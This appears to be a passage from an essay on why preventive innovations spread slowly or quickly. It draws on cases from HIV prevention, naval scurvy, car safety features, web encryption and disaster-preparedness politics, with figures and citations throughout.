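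Whether PrEP or HIV treatment spread faster depends on who should count as a potential adopter. About 33 million people had HIV in 2007, and treatment had reached roughly a tenth of them, a smaller share than the 16% of its target that PrEP reached. But guidelines at the time reserved treatment for people whose immune systems were already badly damaged, and in poorer countries it had reached about 31% of that group. PrEP's target is also a policy goal, not a count of people who would benefit.

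PrEP also started late and then grew quickly. The World Health Organization did not recommend it for everyone at substantial risk until 2015. About 100,000 people had started PrEP by 2016 and over 8 million by 2024, and the number of people using it each year rose by 36% between 2022 and 2023. If that growth had continued, PrEP would have reached the 21.2 million target around 2029. On the logistic curve, the delay came more from a late start than from a shallow slope.

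Several things other than prevention could explain why PrEP has not spread further:

- **Cost.** HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 a year in 2000, before generic drugs cut the price in poor countries to a few hundred dollars and later to less than $100. PrEP arrived after that fall, so cost should have held it back less than it had held back treatment. In America, where the pill had no generic version until 2020, cost was a more serious obstacle.
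- **Access.** People cannot take PrEP if no clinic near them offers it. Kimmel, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *USAID‐supported PrEP introduction and scale up, 2016−2024*, describe how American aid expanded support for PrEP from 14 countries to 43, until the Trump administration ordered the work to stop in January 2025. Over three-quarters of the people who received PrEP in 2023 lived in Africa, so a decline after that date may reflect budgets more than attitudes.
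- **Stigma.** Someone who finds the pills may assume that their owner has HIV or many sexual partners. Visible bracelets encouraged vaccination in Sierra Leone, but visibility can deter people when the signal is embarrassing. Stigma affects treatment too, though patients have a much stronger reason to put up with it.

The size of the benefit differs even more. Without treatment, nearly everyone with HIV eventually dies of it. In iPrEx, the pill averted only about one infection for every 45 people who received it, partly because many often skipped doses. A person may therefore be right to refuse the pill as PrEP but accept it as treatment.

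Continued use is a clearer problem. CDC's *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025) reports that about half of Americans who start daily PrEP stop within six to twelve months. Some will have stopped because their risk fell. But patients who stop HIV treatment can see the virus return in a blood test, while people who stop PrEP usually notice nothing, like the Israeli drivers who stopped removing their radio panels.

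Lenacapavir, an injection needed only every six months, may show how much the daily effort of taking PrEP matters. The FDA approved it in 2022 for patients whose HIV resists other treatments, and in June 2025 as PrEP. Because few patients have such resistant HIV, the drug may well become more common as prevention than as treatment, which would reverse the usual order.

*Modelling the 5‐Year Impact of Twice‐Yearly Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Pre‐Exposure Prophylaxis* (2026) projects that wider use of PrEP without lenacapavir would reduce new HIV cases in the United States by 8.4% between 2025 and 2030. If 85% of users were taking lenacapavir by 2030, the reduction would be 23.8%. These projections assume a level of uptake, so they are not evidence that people will want the injection. Price will also complicate any comparison with the pill. Lenacapavir's American list price is about $28,000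 a year, but manufacturers have agreed to supply generic versions to poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027.

### Scurvy in the British navy

Rogers's most famous case of slow adoption is the British navy's use of citrus juice against scurvy, which killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. As he tells it, Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships in 1601 as an experiment. Most of them stayed healthy, but 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, yet the navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. Rogers adds that the same navy readily accepted new ships and guns.

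Lind's own account makes it hard to blame the slow adoption of citrus on a benefit people couldn't see. He tested six remedies, including cider, vinegar and sea water, on twelve sailors with scurvy, giving each remedy to two men. Of the two who received oranges and lemons, one was fit for duty after six days and the other recovered well enough to nurse the rest. Few performance-improving innovations give such a quick and obvious result. Prevention is harder to see than a cure, but scurvy was common. On Commodore George Anson's voyage around the world in the early 1740s, about 1,400 of roughly 1,900 men died, mostly from disease.

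Fuller histories, such as Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986), put more weight on confusion about what worked. Lancaster seems to have brought bottles of lemon juice for his own ship without intending an experiment. Lind thought that scurvy had several causes, including damp air that blocked perspiration, and he gave the trial only a few paragraphs in his long treatise of 1753. He recommended preserving the juice at sea by heating it into a syrup, which destroyed much of the vitamin C. A captain who tried the syrup might reasonably have concluded that citrus did not work.

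The explorer James Cook added to the confusion. He kept his crews almost free of scurvy in the 1760s and 1770s, but he used many measures at once, including fresh food wherever he landed. He thought well of malt extract, which is nearly useless against scurvy, and poorly of the citrus syrup. Influential doctors in London also favoured malt. Rogers does mention the competing remedies and Lind's lack of prominence, so his own account contains much of the better explanation.

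The contrast with guns is also less clear, because the navy could be slow to adopt performance improvements too when it doubted that they worked. It adopted the carronade, a short and powerful gun, within a few years of its appearance in the late 1770s. But it took up breech-loading guns around 1860, went back to muzzle-loaders after a series of accidents, and did not return to breech-loaders until about 1880. Copper plating for hulls, which kept out shipworm and made ships faster, took almost two decades to come into general use after its first trial in 1761, mainly because the copper corroded the ships' iron bolts.

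The invisibility of prevention did matter later. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages so much that hardly anyone noticed the loss of protection until scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76. When a harm has become rare, people may not notice that their precaution has stopped working.

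### The miners' safety lamp

Some safety devices spread quickly because they also raise output. Coal seams release methane, which a candle flame can ignite. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 people. Three years later the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in fine wire gauze, which cools burning gas enough to stop the flame from passing through to the air outside. Miners tried the lamp underground in January 1816, and collieries across the region soon adopted it.

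The lamp let mine owners open gassy seams that they had left alone as too dangerous. The miners gained less because the lamp gave a dimmer light than a candle, and some of them removed the gauze to see better.

Deaths did not fall after the safety lamp was introduced. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that explosions and other accidents had killed 447 people in the mines of Northumberland and Durham in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after. It attributed the increase to the growth in coal production and to the use of the lamp to work more dangerous seams. Deaths rose by 20% and production probably grew by about as much, so deaths per ton may have changed little. The lamp may have made each seam safer but led miners to work more dangerous ones.

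The same industry was much slower to adopt second shafts, which made mines safer but did nothing for output. Many collieries had only one shaft, so a blockage could trap everyone below. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke and fell down the only shaft of Hartley colliery in Northumberland, and 204 people died. Parliament required a second exit later that year. The difference between lamps and shafts fits the idea that owners adopt safety measures when they profit from them, but a second shaft also cost far more than a set of lamps.

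### How writers choose their cases

Rogers's and Gawande's examples are not a random sample. People remember citrus juice and antisepsis because adoption took so long and so many people died in the meantime. Precautions that everyone adopted within two years and useful machines that took forty years to spread both make dull stories.

Pairing a preventive innovation that spread slowly with a performance-improving one that spread quickly can suggest a large difference between the two kinds where none exists. Suppose that both kinds take twenty years to spread on average, and that the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are fairly short and a few are very long. A writer who picks the slowest of ten preventive innovations and the fastest of ten performance-improving ones will, on average, compare a spread time of 59 years with one of two years.

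The choice of starting date can exaggerate the difference further. The navy took 194 years to adopt citrus counting from Lancaster's voyage, but 48 counting from Lind's trial. Gawande counts from 1846 for anaesthesia, although Davy had suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. Zuck considers this a throwaway remark about a gas too weak for major operations, and notes that a trial that year alarmed everyone present when the subject's face turned purple. These are fair reasons not to count from 1800, but the same caution applies to counting from Lancaster's voyage, because he left no proof that the lemon juice was what protected his crew.

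Preventive innovations that spread quickly are also easy to find. Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, and within about five years doctors were vaccinating people across Europe and in the Americas. Smallpox was common and terrifying, and doctors could test the vaccine by deliberately exposing a vaccinated person to the disease, so its effect was not especially hard to evaluate.

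In a fair test, researchers would list every innovation in some category, such as all the safety and performance features carmakers introduced over several decades, before looking up how long each took to spread.

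## Adoption records from cars and internet security

American car records come close to such a test, and they contradict the claim that preventive innovations spread more slowly. Zoepf (2011), in *Automotive features*, found that safety features and emissions controls had spread through new cars faster than optional features. Zoepf and Heywood (2012), in *Characterizations of Deployment Rates in Automotive Technology*, found the same. They also found no clear causal link between an early legal requirement and fast growth, so the law does not obviously explain the difference.

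### How quickly features spread through new cars

Zoepf and Heywood fitted a logistic curve to the share of new cars that had each feature in each year:

P(t) = K / (1 + αe^(−rt))

Here K is again the ceiling, r is the intrinsic rate of adoption, and α sets when growth takes off. Each curve gives a maximum growth rate and a developmental lag. The maximum growth rate is the most percentage points a feature gains in a year, and it occurs when the feature reaches half its ceiling. The developmental lag is the time from the first production car with the feature to that point of fastest growth.

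Heywood and MacKenzie (2015), in *On the Road toward 2050*, give the maximum growth rates for 35 features of American passenger cars:

| Kind of feature | Average maximum growth, percentage points a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 13.6 | 4.0 to 23.9 |
| Powertrain (engine and transmission) | 7.1 | 2.4 to 13.4 |
| Comfort and convenience | 3.6 | 0.8 to 11.6 |

The average safety feature spread almost four times as fast as the average comfort feature, although the fastest comfort feature spread much faster than the slowest safety feature. Some safety features spread about as fast as carmakers can manage. They redesign each model only about every five years, which makes it hard to add a feature to much more than 20% of new cars in one year.

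Part of the gap may reflect how many people ever want a feature, not how quickly they get it. The maximum growth rate equals rK/4, where K is the ceiling. A safety feature that gains 13.6 percentage points in its best year and ends up on every car has an r of 0.54 and takes about eight years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. A comfort feature that gains 3.6 points in its best year takes about thirty years if it also ends up on every car. But if only 26% of buyers ever want it, as might be true of a sunroof, its r is about 0.55 and it approaches its ceiling about as quickly as the safety feature does. A legal requirement raises the ceiling to 100%, which increases the maximum growth rate even if r stays the same.

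The growth rates also leave out the delay before adoption takes off. General Motors offered airbags on some models in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000 cars with them before withdrawing the option. Airbags returned in the 1980s, and nearly all new cars had them by the late 1990s. Measured only by maximum growth rate, airbags would appear to have spread quickly, despite the decade-long delay. Heywood and MacKenzie report that lags have halved about every thirty years and are now roughly a decade, but they do not compare the lags of safety and comfort features.

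The finding about legal requirements is only that the curves do not show faster growth for features required early than for features required late. But emissions controls would probably have spread very little without rules, because few buyers would have paid for a catalytic converter, which mostly protects other people's air. Zoepf notes that pollution rules also helped drive the adoption of several powertrain features, including fuel injection.

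One reason may be that regulators often wait for carmakers to try a feature first. Balavich, Gregory and colleagues describe this pattern in *Installation Patterns for Emerging Safety Technologies 2000-2015*, using the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, used crash data from cars that already had the system to justify requiring it. When the requirement began to take effect, with 2009 models, almost 90% of models already offered stability control as standard or optional equipment. Fast growth in a feature's use can therefore be a cause of regulation as well as a result.

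Ford helped pay for Zoepf's thesis, and Balavich and colleagues work for Exponent, a consulting firm that carmakers often hire. The idea that the industry adopts safety features voluntarily suits both companies, but that is no reason to doubt the installation figures.

### Why a whole industry moves more slowly than its members

Carmakers have reported details of their engines and transmissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency since 1975. These records cover performance-improving features and suggest another way a rule could speed up adoption.

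Successful powertrain technologies have typically taken at least a decade to reach 60% of new cars and about twenty years to reach their peak. Variable valve timing, which adjusts an engine's valves to suit its speed, took a little over twenty years to reach 80%. Each of the seven largest carmakers added it to about 70% or more of its cars within some five-year period, but the industry as a whole never gained more than 40 percentage points in five years, because the companies started at different times.

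A gain of 70 points in five years is 14 points a year, about the same as the average maximum yearly gain for safety features across the industry. So each carmaker may install safety features no faster than it installs better engines, but carmakers may all install them at the same time because a rule or a new crash test gives them the same deadline. If so, the law greatly affects how quickly the industry adopts safety features, even if it does not make any single company work faster.

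This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it on the 35 features. If it is correct, safety features without a common deadline should spread no faster than powertrain features.

### New cars and cars on the road

Figures that show safety features spreading slowly usually describe all the cars on the road, not just new ones. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, gives figures for both in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). Its figures for new cars count model series, such as the Honda Civic, without weighting them by sales.

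| Feature | First model year | 2023 model series: standard / optional | Registered vehicles with it, 2023 | Expected to reach 95% of registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 100% / 0% | 80%* | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 98% / 1% | 57% | 2040 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 15% / 20% | 7% | after 2050 |
| Front automatic braking | 2006 | 78% / 10% | 28% | 2045 |
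| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 52% / 38% | 30% | 2045 |
| Rear automatic braking | 2013 | 23% / 32% | 7% | 2050 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centering | 2014 | 23% / 31% | 5% | after 2050 |

*Includes vehicles on which it was only an option.

Stability control will have taken 39 years to reach 95% of registered vehicles, although every new model series has had it since 2017. The delay comes from how long cars last. Americans buy 10 to 15 million new vehicles a year and have about 240 million on the road, so any new feature, whether a safety device or a better radio, would take well over a decade to reach nearly all of them, even if every new car had it starting tomorrow.

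The forecasts have been reasonably accurate so far. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) projected that 25 to 30% of registered vehicles would have front automatic braking in 2024, and the institute's later estimate for 2023 was 28%.

The last two rows of the table allow an unusually close comparison, because the two features appeared a year apart and no rule required either. Rear automatic braking is almost purely preventive, since it stops a reversing car before it hits something. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, and many drivers buy it to make long journeys less tiring. By 2023, both were available on practically the same share of new model series and on 12% of registered vehicles. If prevention slowed adoption, rear braking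 should have spread more slowly.

This comparison covers only one pair of features, and neither is purely preventive or purely performance-improving. Lane centering, for example, may also prevent crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the loss institute's sister organisation, has also rated rear braking systems since 2018, which may have helped them spread. But both features were sold in the same period and market, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing ether with antisepsis.

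### Rear-view cameras and the prospect of a rule

Rear-view cameras help prevent drivers from reversing over people, often small children. Infiniti introduced one in the United States in 2002. According to WardsAuto's *Automatic Emergency Braking Installations Take Dramatic Jump*, 22% of new vehicles in 2012 and 91.6% of 2017 models had one. The rule requiring cameras on all new vehicles did not take full effect until May 2018.

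Carmakers had known for years that a rule was coming. In 2008 Congress ordered the regulator to improve drivers' rear view, and the regulator published the final rule in 2014 after several delays. A company that redesigns a car every five years has to prepare for a rule well before it applies, so the rise in camera adoption before 2018 is not evidence that cameras would have spread as quickly without the rule.

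Buyers do not seem to have driven the early growth. In the 2011 model year, cameras were standard on 10% of model series and optional on another 53%, yet only 22% of new vehicles had one a year later. Many buyers who could have bought a camera evidently did not, though some carmakers sold cameras only in expensive packages.

Blind spot monitoring gives some idea of how cameras might have spread without a rule. It rose from 9.8% of new vehicles in 2013 to 38.9% in 2017, or about 7 percentage points a year, compared with 14 for cameras. Cameras may have spread faster because a rule was expected, because they also help with ordinary parking, or both. Drivers notice that help every time they reverse into a tight space, so the camera is partly a performance-improving innovation.

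In March 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make front automatic braking standard on nearly all their vehicles by 2022. WardsAuto reports that the share of new vehicles with it rose from 6.2% in the 2015 model year to 27.0% in 2017, mainly because of Toyota and Mercedes-Benz. But the share with lane-keeping assistance, which the carmakers had not promised to install, rose almost as much over the same two years, from 2.7% to 21.2%.

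The promise may therefore have added little, at least at first. But automatic braking and lane-keeping often use the same camera. Once a company had fitted the camera to keep its promise, lane-keeping would have been cheap to add, so the comparison may understate what the promise achieved.

Features with no preventive purpose can spread even faster. Apple released CarPlay, which shows an iPhone's apps on the car's screen, in 2014, and 35.3% of 2017 models had it, whereas rear-view cameras had taken ten years to reach 22%. CarPlay had the advantage of being mostly software for a screen that many cars already had.

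### Crash ratings

A buyer in a showroom cannot see how a car will behave in a crash. The American government began publishing crash test results in the late 1970s and added star ratings based on them in the 1990s. The ratings are a proxy measure, since a test against a barrier stands in for the crashes drivers might have. They also give carmakers an earlier reward for safety, because a good rating can help sell a car this year, while a safer structure may not save a customer's life for ten years, if ever. Balavich and colleagues describe how carmakers use the results in their advertising.

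Carmakers can respond quickly to a new test. When the European programme Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997, carmakers complained that the standard was too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars within months. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. The first eleven cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers soon began to strengthen their designs.

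Some carmakers strengthened only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it crashed the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough to earn the same rating on the passenger side. The institute then began to rate that side too. A rating can spread the precautions it tests very quickly without helping equally valuable ones that it leaves out.

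A rating can also discourage a particular device. Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering wheel to light the road around a bend, were standard on 15% of new model series in 2015, but the share fell until 2020. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the IIHS's headlight ratings may have contributed, because a car could earn the best rating with good fixed lamps. If fixed lamps light the road well enough, the decline in adaptive headlights does not mean that prevention failed or that carmakers lost interest in lighting the road.

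Much of this progress did not depend on how drivers think about risk. Unlike a seat belt, stability control needs no decision from the driver, because the carmaker has already decided to install it. Such decisions are even more concentrated on the internet, where a few software companies choose settings for billions of people.

### Encrypted web traffic

In the early 2010s, websites sent most pages unencrypted, so anyone on the same network could read or alter them. HTTPS, which encrypts pages in transit, had been available since the mid-1990s, but mainly banks and online shops used it. In 2014, Firefox loaded only about three in ten pages over HTTPS.

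To encrypt a site, its owner had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and renew it before it expired. A certificate is a file in which a recognised authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Visitors got most of the benefit from this work. Many owners also believed that encryption would slow their sites down, although Google had reported in 2010 that encrypting all of Gmail added less than 1% to the load on its servers' processors.

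Between 2010 and 2018, several developments weakened these obstacles:

- In 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a free tool that let anyone in a café take over the accounts of people using the same wireless network. It made a hidden harm easy to demonstrate, and Facebook and Twitter soon offered encryption throughout their sites.
- Certificates became free. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, gave them to all its customers from 2014, as Cloudflare (2026) recalls. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015 and automated installation and renewal as well.
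- Google's Chrome browser began to display the words "Not secure" beside unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers in January 2017, and beside all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Site owners now risked losing visitors, so some of the cost of not encrypting fell on them.
- Encryption became the way to get a faster site. HTTP/2, a protocol published in 2015, lets a browser fetch many parts of a page at once over a single connection. The standard allows unencrypted use, but the makers of the main browsers supported it only over encrypted connections.

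According to Firefox data published by Let's Encrypt, the share of pages loaded over HTTPS was just under 40% when Let's Encrypt opened its service, about 50% a year later, 67% at the end of 2017 and 81% in early 2020. HTTPS took twenty years to approach 40% of page loads, then roughly doubled its share in a little over four years.

Most of the increase to 67% came before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page, so that warning cannot have caused it. Free certificates, the earlier warnings and HTTP/2 arrived too close together for anyone to use these totals to separate their effects. Large sites also switched for their own reasons, particularly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013, and a few very popular sites account for many page loads.

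HTTPS, a preventive innovation, has come very close to universal use. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts the encrypted share of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network at about 98.6% in the summer of 2026. That figure counts requests, and a single page can involve dozens, so it is not exactly comparable with the Firefox series. China was the main exception, at about 87%.

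### Why DNSSEC stayed rare

DNSSEC protects an earlier step, in which the browser looks up a site's numerical address in the domain name system before connecting. An attacker who forges the answer can send the visitor to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, a domain's owner signs its entries so that the servers that look up addresses can reject forgeries.

Engineers published the first version of DNSSEC in 1997 and a more workable one in 2005. In 2010 the system's operators signed the root, the top level on which all other signatures depend. Yet *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (Chung et al., 2017) found that only about 1% of .com domains had signatures. The share was still below 5% in the mid-2020s.

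DNSSEC had none of the advantages that helped HTTPS. Browsers display no warning for an unsigned domain, and a signature does not make a site faster. A signing mistake can also make a site unreachable, because servers that check signatures will reject its domain. Such failures are reported in the news, while the attacks that DNSSEC prevents go unnoticed. In January 2012 NASA made a signing error, and customers of Comcast, one of the first large American internet providers to check signatures, could not reach the agency's website. Some accused Comcast of blocking it. In 2021 a failed attempt to introduce DNSSEC made the messaging service Slack unreachable for many users.

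Low adoption of DNSSEC may also be partly sensible. An attacker who forges an address still lacks a valid certificate for the site, so a browser using HTTPS will usually detect the deception. As HTTPS spread, it left less for DNSSEC to prevent. Here too, one successful precaution reduced demand for another, as widespread bed nets did in Kenya.

Few domains were signed overall, but Chung and colleagues found signatures on about half of those ending in .nl, for the Netherlands, and nearly as many ending in .se, for Sweden. The organisations that run those two endings had offered registrars, the companies that sell domain names, a discount for each signed domain. A registrar that manages hundreds of thousands of domains can sign them all automatically, so a discount too small to interest one site owner could save the registrar a lot of money.

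The American government used a mandate instead. In 2008 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to sign their .gov domains by the end of 2009. Many missed the deadline, but within several years agencies had signed most federal domains. The protection is equally invisible in all these places, so invisibility cannot explain why so few owners of .com domains adopted it.

### Post-quantum encryption

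Post-quantum encryption guards against a harm that has not yet happened. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that browsers and websites have long used to agree on a secret key. Nobody has built such a computer, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one exists, a threat known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

By Rogers's account, post-quantum key agreement should be very hard to spread, because its benefit is distant and uncertain and users could never observe it. Yet its share of human web traffic to Cloudflare has risen quickly, from 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to 52% late that year, according to Cloudflare. By April 2026 it had passed 65%. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the latest figure, 73% in December 2026.

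If the ceiling is 100%, the rise from 29% to 73% in about 23 months implies an r of nearly 1. At that rate, the climb from 10% to 90% would take about four and a half years, compared with eight years for the average safety feature on new cars.

Hardly any of these users chose post-quantum encryption or know that they have it. Both the browser and the server must support it, so Cloudflare's decision to turn it on by default for its network in October 2022 had little effect until browsers supported it too. Google made it the default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, and other browser makers followed. PPC Land also links the rapid growth to these browser defaults. In the Bass model's terms, adoption depended almost entirely on outside influence, without users having to persuade or imitate each other.

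A company still has to choose to set a default, and it must accept the drawbacks now for a benefit that may never come. Several features of post-quantum key agreement made this easier. It adds only about a kilobyte of data in each direction when a connection begins. Google could first try it on a small share of Chrome users and measure any slowdown, even though the benefit was not easy to test. The usual version is also a hybrid, which Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* describes as a combination of an established method and a new one. An attacker has to break both, so adopters lose no existing protection if the new method turns out to be weak.

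That reassurance matters because people cannot learn from experience whether the new method works. In late 2026 Anthropic published new mathematics on the problems the method relies on. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) replied that the resulting attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run.

The 73% figure applies only to part of the web. Every site on Cloudflare's network supports the new method, so the figure mostly measures how many visitors have an up-to-date browser. It also excludes bots, and with them included, the share was 57.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The figure covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to make a second connection to the website's own server, and that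 connection may use an older method, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains.

That second connection depends on the choices of millions of server operators, so no browser default can secure it. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a way to secure more of these connections without any action from the operators. Cloudflare probes each server to learn which methods it supports, then starts with the most secure one. Knowing this in advance can also make connections faster by saving a round of messages. Servers that lack post-quantum support still need an upgrade.

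Websites have been much slower to adopt post-quantum certificates, which would prevent an attacker with a quantum computer from impersonating a site, than post-quantum key agreement. Connections that use the new key agreement still rely on older certificates, and Cloudflare hopes to be ready to issue post-quantum ones by the end of March 2027. The same companies are responsible for both changes, and both protect against quantum computers, so a general reluctance to prevent distant harms cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is size, since a standard post-quantum signature takes up about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Another is that certificates are less urgent, because attackers can already record traffic to decrypt later but cannot use a quantum computer to impersonate a website until a capable one exists.

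The companies' view of the danger can change quickly. In April 2026, Cloudflare planned to complete both changes by 2029. In December, Cloudflare (2026) moved the deadline up to 2027, saying that research accelerated by AI had made the matter more urgent.

The same traffic data allow a comparison with HTTP/3, a performance-improving innovation that makes pages load faster on unreliable connections. Like post-quantum encryption, it needs support from both browser and server. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, HTTP/3's share of requests to Cloudflare fell from 23.0% to 20.2%, while the share using post-quantum encryption rose from 32.0% to 57.3%. Some of the fall is probably due to a growing share of bots, few of which use HTTP/3, and some office networks block the kind of traffic it relies on. Even so, post-quantum encryption, whose benefit users cannot see, spread far faster than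 HTTP/3.

### Which conditions removed the drag

In most of these cases, several helpful conditions were present together. Rear-view cameras had an approaching rule and a benefit in everyday parking, and HTTPS had warnings, free certificates and faster pages. DNSSEC and post-quantum key agreement provide better evidence about single conditions. DNSSEC did well only where there was a mandate or a payment to registrars. Post-quantum key agreement spread through software defaults, with no public rating and no gain in speed for ordinary users. Governments have told their own agencies to adopt it, but those orders apply to few people who browse the web. A default therefore seems to be enough when the precaution adds little burden and a few companies control the software.

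There is strong evidence that manufacturers redesign products to pass ratings tests, but the examples from Volvo and the IIHS do not show how much of the pressure came from buyers. Bundling has the least direct support, because HTTPS was already growing when HTTP/2 appeared and no one offered HTTP/2 without encryption to a comparable group of sites.

Only the ratings and Firesheep made a hidden danger easier to see. The other remedies gave the decision-maker a quicker reward, penalized delay, or spared the user from deciding, but left the averted harm as invisible as before. This suggests that invisibility is a serious obstacle mainly when many people must each be convinced.

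These remedies did less to speed up adoption in the early years. For a decade, fewer than a quarter of new vehicles had cameras, and for two decades, less than half of page loads used HTTPS. A regulator needs crash data from cars that already have the feature, and a browser maker can hardly warn users away from unencrypted pages while most pages are unencrypted. In both industries, the first adopters had an immediate reason to pay. Luxury carmakers wanted something new to sell, and banks and shops could not do business online without encryption.

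## Evidence from elections and organisations on credit for averted harm

In a government or a large firm, the person who decides on a precaution often spends other people's money and would not personally suffer the harm. A mayor who builds a flood wall may have left office before the next flood. The mayor's stake is credit, in the form of votes, promotion or reputation. Evidence about individuals therefore does not by itself show how governments and firms behave. Depending on what is rewarded, an official may neglect prevention despite understanding the odds perfectly, or spend heavily on it despite underweighting rare events.

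### What voters reward

The American federal government spends money both on preparing for natural disasters and on relief after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of this spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for nearly all of America's 3,141 counties, covering the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more money in the three years before the election, allowing for each county's lasting political leanings and for national swings.

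An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

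Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Nationally, damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles. A 1% increase would therefore cost $6.7 million and prevent about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra added the later benefits, using a 4% annual interest rate and assuming that projects lose 6% of their value each year. This raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

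The $15 figure is very uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105% implies a total between about $3 and $27. The calculation also applies the percentage reduction to damage nationwide, although in any one cycle about 65% of counties had no preparedness spending to increase. Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

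They then looked for the reason voters ignored preparedness. If voters could not tell which president deserved the credit, projects that began and ended within one term should have won votes, but they did not. Larger projects did no better than small ones. If voters had short memories, they should have responded much more to spending in the last year before an election, but they did not.

Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not when it funded work that served a whole community, such as clearing debris.

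Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study largely compares cheques with public works. This makes the result weaker evidence against prevention than it first appears. A fairer test would compare payments for storm damage with payments for preparedness, such as strengthening a roof, but there were too few preparedness payments for a useful estimate. The study also doesn't compare flood defences with a performance-improving project, such as a faster road.

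Some preparedness spending may have won votes. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in these communities than in other counties. The agency did not choose the communities at random, so something other than the grants may explain the difference.

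A disaster elsewhere can also make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, and some repairs were finished by then, so these figures probably exaggerate how quickly people lost interest.

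### Surveys that point the other way

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, while 20% preferred relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, gave similar results.

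They also described an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. In others, the governor had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Real votes offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put on general election ballots and that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. But one more defeat would have put the rate below average, and supporters held some of these votes soon after a disaster.

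The surveys and the election results can both be right. Every survey respondent was told what the imaginary governor had spent, and referendum voters see the project on the ballot, but few voters in a presidential election know what Washington has spent on their local flood defences. If this explains the difference, the main obstacle is that voters do not see the precaution, and they might reward it if they knew about it, even without seeing the disaster it averts. Vaccination bracelets in Sierra Leone worked in much the same way, by making a precaution visible.

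However, the surveys probably overstate how much credit a real governor would get for preventing harm. People's stated intentions change more easily than their behaviour, and relief may seem far more valuable to someone whose house has just flooded than to someone answering a questionnaire.

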